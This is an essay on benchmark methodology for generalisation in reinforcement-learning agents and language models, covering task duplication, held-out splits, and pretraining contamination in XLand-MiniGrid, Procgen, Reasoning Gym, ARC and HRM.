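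Their solution is to put a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program compares the answers from the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the holdout set needs about

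n ≈ √B × ln(m) ÷ τ²

examples. Here m is the number of questions, τ is the largest acceptable error, and B is the number of times the two answers may differ before the budget runs out. Going from a thousand questions to a million only doubles n, as long as B stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, most agents score higher on training levels than on new ones, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. Comparing the test set with a validation set instead of the training levels would avoid this, because only overfitting to the validation set would use up the budget. The guarantee also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, which is true of levels from a generator but not of a dozen hand-picked mazes.

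### Hidden games in the Procgen competition

Organisers can also hide the test from researchers. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2020 that added four secret games to Procgen's 16. Entrants submitted training programs, which the organisers ran on the hidden games to produce agents. They then tested the agents on 1,000 random levels per game. To measure generalisation, the organisers limited training to 200 levels and 8 million steps.

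This prevented entrants from designing their programs around the hidden games, but the agents still trained on those games. A high score therefore shows that a learning method works on an unfamiliar game, not that an already trained agent can play one. In the generalisation track, the winning team scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. Almost every finalist had tuned its settings, and the organisers report that tuning improved results significantly.

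One hidden game, Caterpillar, made up half of the score in the first round and was used again in the second round and the final. The organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions, and a team could learn something about the hidden games from any score that included them. Entrants had little chance of fitting the 1,000 random levels, but fitting the hidden games was a greater risk because there were only four.

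These games also made up only a fifth of the score in the final, down from half in the second round. Each finalist's result was the best of three trials. If trial scores are normally distributed, this overstates a method's average by about 0.85 standard deviations, which favors methods whose scores vary more between trials.

### What better tests cost

Hidden games take more labour and computing than any other protection. Someone has to design them, and they stop working as a fair test once entrants have seen them or received enough scores to tune for them. The organisers must also run the training. Each finalist's program had to train on 20 games, three times each, in two tracks, for a total of 120 runs. At the competition's limit of two hours per run on one graphics processor, that is up to 240 hours per team. Private test tasks for finished agents, such as those in the ARC puzzle contests,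 don't require the organisers to do any training, but someone still has to create and guard the tasks.

In a task space as large as XLand's, setting aside a validation set leaves almost as many tasks for training and testing. In the version of Dark-Room with only 100 goals, a validation set would have to take goals away from one or the other. Small validation sets also make it harder to choose the better of two similar agents. A validation set protects the final score only if researchers rarely look at that score.

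Fresh levels for each evaluation prevent researchers from tuning a method to particular levels, but not from tuning it to the generator itself. The main test in *No Regrets* takes 100,000 episodes per agent before the second run, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real robot. Comparisons between papers become noisier because each paper uses different levels. If scores on individual levels have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average scores of two equally good agents will typically differ by about 0.006 when each plays its own 10,000 levels, and by about 0.06 when each plays 100. Researchers can avoid this by running older agents on the new levels, if those agents are still available.

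Limiting submissions is easy for the organisers. It helps most when entrants use each score to plan their next attempt, because an ordinary test set can then become misleading after about as many attempts as it has tasks. But a team whose program crashes loses one of its few chances, and all entrants get less feedback about why a method failed.

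## Tests built from the same parts as training

A test can still consist entirely of objects, rules and kinds of goal that the agent has practised with, even if researchers remove every duplicate, keep the test tasks secret and look at the test score only once. XLand's held-out games, for example, use the same 212 predicates as its training games. A high score on such a test shows that the agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts. How strong this evidence is depends on how much the arrangements differ from those in training.

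### Three ways for a task to be new

- **Interpolation.** The test task lies between training tasks on some scale. An agent might train on toy grids with two walls and with six, then face grids with four.
- **Recombination.** The agent has met every part of the test task, but never together. It might train on grids with a red goal and four walls, and on grids with a blue goal and no walls, then face a blue goal and four walls.
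- **New parts.** The test task contains something that no training task did, such as a purple object or a locked door.

The training generator can never produce a task with new parts. It may or may not be able to produce the other two kinds, since filtering does not change which tasks it can produce.

Whether a test task contains a new part or only recombines familiar ones depends on how one divides tasks into parts. For an agent that has seen purple spheres and yellow pyramids, a purple pyramid is a new part if the parts are whole objects, but a recombination if they are colours and shapes.

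*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of recombination. A language model breaks each task into a flow chart of sub-goals, such as "pick up a blue key", and the agent earns a reward for completing each one. The agent's network also receives a numerical summary of the current sub-goal's description, in which similar descriptions have similar numbers. After training on two tasks, the agent solved a third, made of familiar sub-goals, without further training. The researchers limit their claim to new compositions "within the same domain". Even that result depends heavily on the language model, which decided how to combine the sub-goals when it wrote the new task's flow chart, leaving the agent to carry out steps it already knew.

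### 135 million tasks with one plot

DeepMind never released XLand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative that uses XLand's system of goals and production rules on a small grid, which makes it very fast. In most of the paper's experiments, the agent isn't told the goal or the rules and has to discover them over repeated attempts at the same task.

In PutNear, one of the first environments, the agent must put two particular objects side by side. One of them is missing at the start and appears only when the agent brings together two other objects, which then vanish. A second rule, with a different object, makes the task impossible if the agent triggers it. There are 28 objects (four shapes in seven colours), and six of them have a role in each task. Nikulin and colleagues count 135,626,400 distinct tasks, not including variations in where the objects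 start.

That number falls quickly if some tasks count as the same:

| Changes that leave a task the same | Different tasks |
|---|---:|
| None | 135,626,400 |
| One rearrangement of colours for all shapes | 152,224 |
| A separate rearrangement of colours for each shape | 2,560 |
| Any exchange of objects, whatever their shape | 1 |

The third row uses XLand's kind of recolouring. Since there are more colours than roles, any colours can become any others, and only the shapes matter. Four of the roles can each have any of four shapes, and the two objects that combine can have any of ten pairs of shapes, which gives 4^4 × 10 = 2,560 combinations of shapes. The last row assumes that no shape has a special function, unlike in environments where keys open locked doors.

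The last row contains only a single task, which limits what a random test on PutNear can measure. An agent could learn one procedure that works on every task: try pairs of objects until something new appears, remember which pairs to avoid, and then carry the new object to each of the others. Learning this procedure and applying it to any six objects is an achievement, but testing the agent on a million more PutNear tasks would only confirm it again.

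### What "unique" means in a benchmark of a million tasks

The library later gained ready-made benchmarks, each with at least a million rule sets. A rule set consists of a goal, its production rules and the objects to place. Objects come in ten colours and seven shapes, which gives 70 combinations. The generator builds each rule set backwards from the goal. If the goal is to hold a red ball, the generator can leave the ball off the grid and add a rule that makes it from a pyramid and a square, then add rules that make the pyramid and the square, and so on. These rules form a tree with the goal at its root. The generator also cuts some branches short at random and adds distractor rules and objects.

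| Benchmark | Greatest depth of the tree | Distractor rules, at most | Distractor objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Generating large numbers of tasks took more than five hours, much of it spent filtering out repeats. Nikulin and colleagues don't mention recolouring when they describe this filter, and it cannot have removed every recoloured copy from the trivial benchmark. A trivial task has no rules, only three distractors and a goal that names one or two objects. If each shape's colours can change separately, only the type of goal and the shapes distinguish one task from another. That allows at most 24,696 different tasks, excluding goals tied to a position on the grid. Including those goals, on the largest grid of 25 by 25 cells, gives fewer than 450,000, too few for the benchmark's million tasks to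 all be different.

The library's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, shows how to shuffle a benchmark and use 80% of the tasks for training and the rest for testing. If the trivial benchmark has about 25,000 tasks that differ in more than colour, each appears in about 40 colourings on average, so nearly every test task will have recoloured copies in training. The deeper benchmarks allow far more structures, so this calculation doesn't show whether they also contain many recoloured copies.

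According to the same page, the benchmarks can change. If they do, task number 500 may become a different task, and the test half of one version could include tasks that an agent trained on in another. Researchers can guard against this by storing the rule sets, or hashes of them, along with the task numbers.

### Withholding kinds of goal

In one experiment, Nikulin and colleagues told the agent the goal and rules, trained it on 65,536 tasks from the medium benchmark and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple new tasks, though not in the fewest steps. Its 20th-percentile score was close to zero, meaning that it scored almost nothing on at least a fifth of the tasks. So a test that only recombines familiar parts can still be hard when tasks have several rules.

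They also ran a stricter test that withheld whole types of goal. Training kept three:

- hold an object
- stand next to an object
- put two objects next to each other

The test used the other goal types, including goals that specify a side, such as putting one object directly above another. About 300,000 training tasks remained in each benchmark, and the researchers sampled 4,096 test tasks. They plot the gap between training and test scores but don't state its size. They expect that withholding rule types as well would widen the gap.

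The withheld goals are similar to the training goals. An agent that puts the right two objects next to each other, without regard to direction, will put the first above the second about a quarter of the time. The main evaluation allows 25 attempts at each task, so the agent has many chances to find the right side by chance and then repeat what worked. The test tasks also use the same 70 objects as training. Success would show that the agent can handle a reward condition it has never met, but the agent would not need to learn much that is new.

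### Withholding objects

OpenXLand is a three-dimensional counterpart. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Brennan, Williams and colleagues released six million worlds and six million sets of production rules, which combine into 36 trillion tasks. Each data set consists of files numbered from 1 to 1 million, so researchers can split it by number. For comparing agents, though, Brennan and colleagues propose withholding some objects from training. Every rule set that contains at least one of these objects goes into the test set, and the rest form the training set. They report no scores on this test in the main text.

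The rules and goals in a test built from the same parts as training have been described as entirely novel. Each rule set is new as a whole, but most of its contents also appear in training. Suppose there are 70 objects, as in XLand-MiniGrid, and every rule set uses six different ones chosen at random. If seven objects were withheld from training, about 48% of the rule sets would contain at least one of them and be reserved for the test. In 78% of those, only one of the six objects would be new, and sometimes it would be a distractor that the agent can ignore. Separate scores for test tasks that can't be solved without a withheld object would make the results much easier to interpret.

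The form of the agent's observations also matters. XLand-MiniGrid describes each cell with two code numbers, for the tile's type and colour, and a network typically learns separate weights for each code. If a shape never appears in training, its weights keep their random starting values, and the test measures how the agent responds to noise. Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their library can also draw the grid as an image. An agent that sees images can at least use what it learned from familiar shapes, since a new shape has similar edges and colours. OpenXLand's agents see images, so it is better suited to tests with withheld objects.

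### Which tasks were new in other studies

XLand-MiniGrid has become a common source of tasks, but papers that use it differ in what they hold out. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) recorded agents learning 28,876 tasks from the medium benchmark and 10,000 from the trivial one. They trained a second network to predict each agent's next action from its history, a method called algorithm distillation. The aim is for that network to learn how to improve, so that it gets better at a new task from one episode to the next without any change to its weights.

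They tested the network on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each, but do not state how they chose the tasks. With the trivial data, the network's average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The agents that supplied that data finished with an average of 0.915, so much higher returns were possible. Recoloured copies may have contributed to even this modest rise. If the test tasks came from the same benchmark, roughly a third or more of them would have had a recoloured copy among the 10,000 training tasks.

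Poor generalisation may not fully explain the low test scores. After training on the medium data, the network also did badly on training tasks with many rules, so the test scores can't separate a failure to generalise from a failure to learn the training tasks.

A recombined task in the medium data may also contain little that is new. The 70 objects form 2,415 pairs. If an average task has three rules that each combine two objects, the training set contains each pair about 36 times. At test time the agent would have seen practically every pair combined before, and only the way the rules link together would be new. Nikulin and colleagues list the shared tree structure as a limitation.

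Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short description of their own situation while they learned to act. They chose 60 tasks, 20 each from the small, medium and high benchmarks, and compared learning curves and final returns on those tasks. This is a reasonable way to study how fast agents learn, but it doesn't test generalisation. Readers who know XLand-MiniGrid as a generalisation test could easily misinterpret the scores.

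| Experiment | Training tasks | Test tasks | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand-MiniGrid, told the goal and rules | 65,536 | 1,024 | Combinations |
| XLand-MiniGrid, withheld goals | About 300,000 | 4,096 | Types of goal |
| OpenXLand's proposed test | Rule sets without the withheld objects | Rule sets with at least one | Objects |
| XLand-100B | 28,876 | 1,024, choice not described | Probably combinations |
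| ARM-FM | 2 | 1 | A combination of sub-goals |
| Nasir and colleagues | 60 | The same 60 | Nothing |

### Tasks that people wrote

A person can write tasks that a generator would almost never produce. Stooke and colleagues added 42 such tasks, including Hide and Seek, to XLand's generated test. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team did the same for AdA, adding 30 single-player and 28 two-player tasks to the 1,000 generated ones. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team chose tasks that make intuitive sense to people and require many kinds of behaviour, and checked that none of them was in the training set.

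AdA did well on most of the hand-written tasks. On the 30 single-player tasks, its median score rose with the number of attempts at least as steeply as the human players' median did. In one task, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to find out which objects to combine and which combination leads to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs when it had one or two attempts, and when it had eight, it scored nearly as well as a copy that had trained on the hand-written tasks.

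The team divides AdA's reward on each task by the reward of that specially trained copy, so a score of 1 means that AdA matched the copy, which may not have played perfectly. Some human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which the team describes as "extremely rare in XLand". The generated test was unlikely to expose this failure. If one task in 10,000 needs a tool, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one, and a single failure would barely change the average score. People also failed a task that AdA solved (Small Workstation, All Rules Visible), probably because it needs precise control.

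*Kinetix* (2024) continues the practice with physics-based control tasks. It includes a generator of random levels and 74 hand-designed levels, including Pinball, Lorry and Catapult. The levels come in three sizes, and the observation format lets an agent trained on one size act in another. Researchers can therefore train on small random levels and test on large hand-designed ones, but this changes both the size of the levels and how they were made. Testing on large random levels as well would show which change caused a drop in performance.

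### The case for random samples

The mathematics of sampling favours generated tests. If researchers draw n test tasks at random and scores run from 0 to 1, then with 95% probability the measured average lies within

√(ln(40) ÷ 2n)

of the agent's true average over everything the generator produces. For 1,000 tasks this is 0.043. The result requires no assumptions about the agent, only that the test tasks are a random sample and played no part in producing or choosing it. No such statement is possible for AdA's 30 hand-written tasks, which are no more a random sample than the hand-designed mazes that Rutherford and colleagues criticised.

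A defender of hand-made tests can reply that people chose the generator's probabilities too. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks with one rule and 20% of tasks with six. Its average is 76% if four-fifths of the tasks have one rule and the rest have six, and 34% if those proportions are reversed. Sampling theory gives a precise estimate of whichever average the designer picks, but it does not establish which one measures general ability. In the extreme case of PutNear, even a very precise average would describe only a single plot.

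### The case for leaving the support

People who build open-ended environments usually want agents that can cope with situations nobody planned for. Brennan and colleagues therefore have good reason to propose a test with withheld objects. If researchers test only on tasks the generator could produce, they have to assume the answer to the most interesting question, which is whether agents can handle tasks it couldn't. Brennan and colleagues also cite encouraging evidence from AdA, which completed a task that required pushing an object instead of picking it up.

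Testing outside the support is difficult because there are countless ways to leave it and no natural way to average over them. A purple cube, a locked door and a change in gravity are all new, and an agent might handle one and fail at the others. If a new symbol in the goal means "above" and nothing in training or the test reveals this, even the best possible agent can only guess, so failing wouldn't show a weakness in the agent. A fair test with new parts has to let the agent find out what they do, as AdA could by making repeated attempts.

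Spacer Tool is weaker evidence for this position than it might seem. The team calls such situations extremely rare, which suggests that the generator could produce them. If so, researchers could have found the failure without testing outside the generator's range. They would divide the tasks into kinds, draw extra test tasks from the rare kinds, and report results for each kind separately. They could still recover the overall average by weighting each kind's result by how often the generator produces that kind.

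The main result should be the score on the random sample, because it is the only score with a stated margin of error. But it supports claims only about tasks from that generator. Claiming that an agent is generally capable also requires the other tests, with each task or family of tasks scored separately, because an average across them has no clear meaning.

### Reporting scores by distance

Researchers can also show how the score changes as test tasks become less familiar. They measure how far each test task is from the nearest training task and report a score for each range of distances. The same calculation that rejects near-duplicates works here, but without a threshold that forces a choice between "too close" and "new":

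```
for each test task t:
    d(t) = smallest distance from t to any training task,
           over all recolourings
group the test tasks by d(t)
for each group:
    report the number of tasks and the average score
report tasks with new parts separately
```

A simple way to measure the distance between two rule sets like those in XLand-MiniGrid is to count the objects, rules and goal types that would have to change to turn one into the other. For example, "hold the ball made from a pyramid and a square" is one change away from "stand next to the ball made from a pyramid and a square".

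Two agents with the same average can look very different when reported this way. Suppose half the test tasks are near a training task, 30% are at a middle distance and 20% are far away:

| Agent | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agent B is the better choice for unfamiliar tasks, but the overall average does not show this. A real random sample may contain very few far tasks. With only 20 far tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4 between them, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09, so researchers would need to generate more far tasks on purpose.

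Tasks far from the training tasks tend to be harder, because a task with nine rules can differ from its neighbours in more ways than a task with one. If scores fall with distance, the cause might be difficulty alone. XLand-100B breaks down scores by number of rules but not by distance. Breaking them down by both would show whether distance matters among tasks with the same number of rules.

This kind of report would also help explain why more training tasks improve test scores. In XLand-100B, test returns rose as the number of training tasks grew from 100 to 3,000. A larger training set gives the network more variety to learn from, but it also puts each test task closer to its nearest training task. If the network trained on 3,000 tasks still did better than the one trained on 100 when this distance was the same, it would have learned something that generalizes better. If the two networks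 did equally well at each distance, the improvement would come from the test tasks being closer to the training tasks.

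## Language models that may have met the tasks before

An agent that starts with random weights has trained only on the tasks its researchers gave it, so they can check every test task against a complete record of its training. Many newer agents start from a language model, a neural network already trained to predict text from a large part of the public internet. Separating training seeds from test seeds has no effect on this earlier training, called pretraining.

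Suppose the toy generator's developers put their code online with a file of 100 solved test grids. A language model pretrained a year later may have learned from that file. Even if researchers then trained it on other seeds and rejected every mirrored or recoloured copy of a test grid, it could still produce "right, right, up, up" from memory. The code alone would help the model less, because it can hardly work out which grid seed 17 produces without running the program. But the code does reveal the rules, and it may include a solver.

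Some of what a model learns this way is legitimate general knowledge, such as how to search a maze. This knowledge still changes what a test score means, because the agent may have had the skill before reinforcement learning began. The formula for inflation from leaked tasks still applies, but researchers who didn't build the language model usually can't search its training text, so they don't know what share of the test leaked.

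### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Generators suit this method because they can supply both the problems and the checks. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems, games and other subjects. They write that it removes worries about memorisation by ensuring that "no two generated instances are identical".

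That can't be true of the simplest tasks. In one experiment, a model learns to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words. Only 17,576 three-letter strings exist, and perhaps a thousand are English words, so a long training run has to repeat some. The generators also have settings for variable names, number formats and the framing of a problem, which change its presentation but not its difficulty. They can therefore produce renamed copies of a task by design, as XLand's generator can. The paper's main text describes no check for such copies.

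Most of the paper's tests of generalisation avoid the problem by holding out whole kinds of task. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several kinds of task from one subject and tested it on another kind from the same subject. Its score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 40.3% to 42.3% in the cognition category. Each test had 50 problems, so the cognition gain equals one problem. Training on one subject sometimes helped with another. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model's algebra score rose from 24% to 53%, and its geometry score from 1% to 23%.

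In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each with a text template, a problem generator and a program that checks answers. Training starts with the easiest problems in each environment. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the generator moves up a level. For their main test of generalisation, they picked 50 environments at random, generated 50 "distinct" problems from each, and trained only on up to 256 of the other 350 environments. They don't specify in the main text whether problems that differ only in their labels count as distinct.

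Renamed copies of a problem within one environment matter little, since all of that environment's problems are on the same side of the split. But two environments can be closely related, and a random split could put one in training and the other in the test. Pretraining is a bigger concern. Many of the environments come from programming competitions, classical algorithms and well-known puzzles such as Sudoku, and many solutions to these are online. Zeng and colleagues call their test out-of-distribution, which is accurate for the reinforcement learning but may not be for the language model's pretraining.

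Two later systems extend the approach. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments that generate picture puzzles during training, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a broad collection of generated problems mainly as text for a model to complete. A model is unlikely to have seen a particular large instance of a newly generated problem, but it may already know that kind of puzzle well.

### Finishing a question from its first half

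One way to find out whether a model has memorised a test is to show it part of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several collections of mathematics problems. One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the language model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7.

 

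The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a language model for mathematics from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama3.1-8B is a model of similar size from another developer.

| Collection | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
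| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two AIME rows are the most informative comparison because they come from the same competition in consecutive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% of those in LiveMathBench. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model has not seen the problems than a high rate is that it has, because a model may recognise a problem and recall its answer without being able to recite the question. For example, the models could hardly complete any of MinervaMath, although it dates from 2022.

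### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why Qwen models in earlier research had improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. They repeated the experiment on MATH-500, giving a reward of 1 with probability one half regardless of the model's answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, while a Llama model improved little or got worse. Part of Qwen's gain came from learning the expected answer format.

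They then generated arithmetic problems with between 1 and 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. For the 5-step and 10-step problems, they used 700 for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards now produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

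The longer problems are almost certainly new, because there are more than 10^15 ways to write a 5-step calculation, even without fractions, powers or brackets. The researchers call the whole collection clean, but that is doubtful for the 1-step problems, since calculations such as 7 × 8 appear all over the internet.

They attribute the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards push it both ways, and the algorithm tends to correct it at either limit. A word with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so the corrections only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, including memorised answers.

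The comparison doesn't fully isolate memorisation. The arithmetic problems test a narrower skill than MATH-500 does, and because their answers have long decimals, the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. Still, the results on the shortened questions make memorisation the most plausible explanation.

This calls for caution about one of Reasoning Gym's results. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on the MATH collection, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1. Stojanovski and colleagues present the gains as a transfer of skills, but some of Qwen's gain could be better recall of familiar problems. However, Wu and colleagues did not test that model, and the instruction-trained Qwen model they did test gained little from random rewards.

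### Puzzles with new names or new logic

Another approach is to change a problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is. The solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob a knave. The researchers' program can change a puzzle in six ways:

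| Change | Example | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one character's statement | Oliver says "If I am a knight, so is Jacob" | Different |
| Replace one detail | Oliver says that Jacob is a knight | Different |
| Use uncommon names | Oliver becomes Zephyr | Same |
| Use other names for the roles | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Same |
| Reorder the statements | Jacob speaks first | Same |
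| Exchange the roles | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie | Same, with the two words exchanged |

The first two changes produce near-duplicates, and the other four produce versions of the same task. To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues count the puzzles that a model solves only in their original form:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) ÷ all puzzles

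If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 40 of those again after a change, its score is 0.5.

The researchers trained two language models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters and tested them on 100 different ones. However, the generator numbers the characters, and swapping characters 1 and 2 throughout a puzzle changes its description but not its logic, so a test puzzle could match a training puzzle except for the numbering. This could matter for puzzles with two characters, which are so few that the researchers used only 200 for training. With eight characters there are about 10^24 puzzles, so an accidental match is very unlikely even though each puzzle can be numbered in 40,320 ways.

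Memorisation scores on eight-character training puzzles were around 0.5 under various changes to the puzzles. Changes to the logic generally caused more failures than changes to the wording. But the models had also learned to reason. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no new eight-character puzzles before training, and solved 52% after training on 10,000 such puzzles with answers but no explanations. As Llama3-8B trained, it memorised more puzzles overall, but of the puzzles it could solve, it failed a smaller share after they were changed.

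### How to read a drop after renaming

Swapping the roles, so that knights lie, had by far the largest effect. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score reached about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. If so, much of this score comes from the usual meaning of "knight" rather than from memory of particular puzzles.

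The same ambiguity affects renamed versions of Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. Suppose researchers replace "pick up" with "forget" and "block" with "Tuesday", and define the new words in the instructions. Every plan still works after translation. A model that does worse on the renamed version may have memorised Blocksworld plans, or it may have trouble keeping track of the new definitions.

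Researchers can separate these explanations by renaming some newly written problems too. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| Problems | Original words | New words | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published years ago | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Newly written | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The model can't have memorised the new problems, so unfamiliar wording alone seems to lower its score by about 0.15. Memorisation might explain the remaining 0.10, provided the two sets are equally difficult and the new words are equally awkward in both.

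A model that does just as well after renaming may still have seen the problem before. It may translate the new words back into the old ones and recall the answer, or its training may have included renamed copies. Models probably get better at this translation as they become more capable, which would make renaming a less useful test for memorisation.

### Eight orientations and ten colours

Whether a model has already seen an ARC puzzle depends on what counts as having seen it. François Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs contests based on them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People design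 the tasks by hand, and each is meant to follow a different rule.

Because there are so few tasks, developers use symmetries to enlarge their training data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common method of making 1,000 versions of each puzzle by combining the eight orientations of a grid with random swaps of its ten colours. There are up to 8 × 10! = 29,030,400 possible versions. The same change must apply to both grids in a pair, so that a rule such as "objects fall down" consistently becomes "objects fall left".

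XLand's developers used symmetries to remove tasks from training, while ARC's contestants use them to add tasks. The two practices are compatible only if the added tasks are versions of training tasks, not test tasks. The training data for one well-known model included versions of the test tasks.

### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted wide attention in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters and was not pretrained on internet text, yet its developers reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks of the first ARC set. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined where this score came from.

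HRM trained on 960 tasks: 400 ARC training tasks, 160 tasks from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. Its training included only the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks, never the grids that counted towards its score, and ARC Prize does not regard this as leakage. Any solver is allowed to use the demonstrations, and HRM trains on about a thousand versions of each.

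When ARC Prize's researchers removed the other 560 tasks and trained HRM only on the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%. They conclude that most of its performance comes from memorising solutions to those tasks. Its architecture mattered much less, since an ordinary network of the same size came within about 5 points. The extra versions of each task were important, but 300 per task worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

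When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and an identifier for the task and the version, but not the demonstrations. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier, so it cannot attempt a task absent from its training. The Tiny Recursive Model, a later and even smaller model, has the same dependence. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct identifier with a blank or random one reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

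XLand's filter would have rejected all the training data that HRM made from the evaluation tasks, and without that data HRM could not have answered any questions. HRM's 41% is a fair score under ARC's rules, but it measures how well HRM learns a rule from a few examples of it, and is weak evidence of whether a trained network can handle a new task. A recolouring test would not reveal this, because HRM has already trained on recoloured copies.

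ARC Prize also ran HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, 9 points lower than on the public tasks. HRM's training and testing form a single run, so it trained on the demonstrations of the hidden tasks too. The drop is about 1.7 standard errors, and the two sets may differ in difficulty, so the drop isn't strong evidence that HRM's developers had tuned it to the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set of ARC puzzles, HRM scored 2%.

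### Sudoku-Extreme

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced HRM, also tested it on a new collection, Sudoku-Extreme. The collection combines easier puzzles from existing collections with puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. A solver that works by guessing must undo an average of 22 wrong guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.45 in a recent collection of handmade puzzles. HRM trained on 1,000 examples.

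A compilation of this kind needs a careful split because two sources may contain symmetric copies of the same puzzle. Comparing canonical forms would catch these copies.

Enthusiasts discuss famous hard puzzles online and post their solutions, so some of these puzzles may be in a language model's pretraining data. HRM started from random weights and had no pretraining. A train-test split that is fair to HRM could therefore favour a language model tested on the same puzzles.

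### Colour names that nobody supplied

The ARC-AGI-2 contest has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk of leakage. Scores on the fully private tasks decide the contest, and entrants' programs run on those tasks without internet access.

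In late 2025, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the organisers noticed that secrecy may not be enough. The model received the grids as arrays of numbers from 0 to 9, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in ARC's own displays. Assigning the ten colour names to the numbers at random would get both right only once in 90 tries.

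ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC data. It calls the result overfitting on knowledge, meaning that a model trained on the public tasks can do better on the private ones without having seen them, if the two are similar enough. ARC Prize believes this is helping models on both of the first two sets, but doesn't know by how much.

The colour names prove that the model recognised the format, which it could have learned from any code for displaying ARC grids, but not that it solved tasks by recalling similar ones. Randomly swapping the numbers that stand for colours in each private task would give some indication of how much the familiar coding helps, though the model would still benefit from having practised on hundreds of similar rules.

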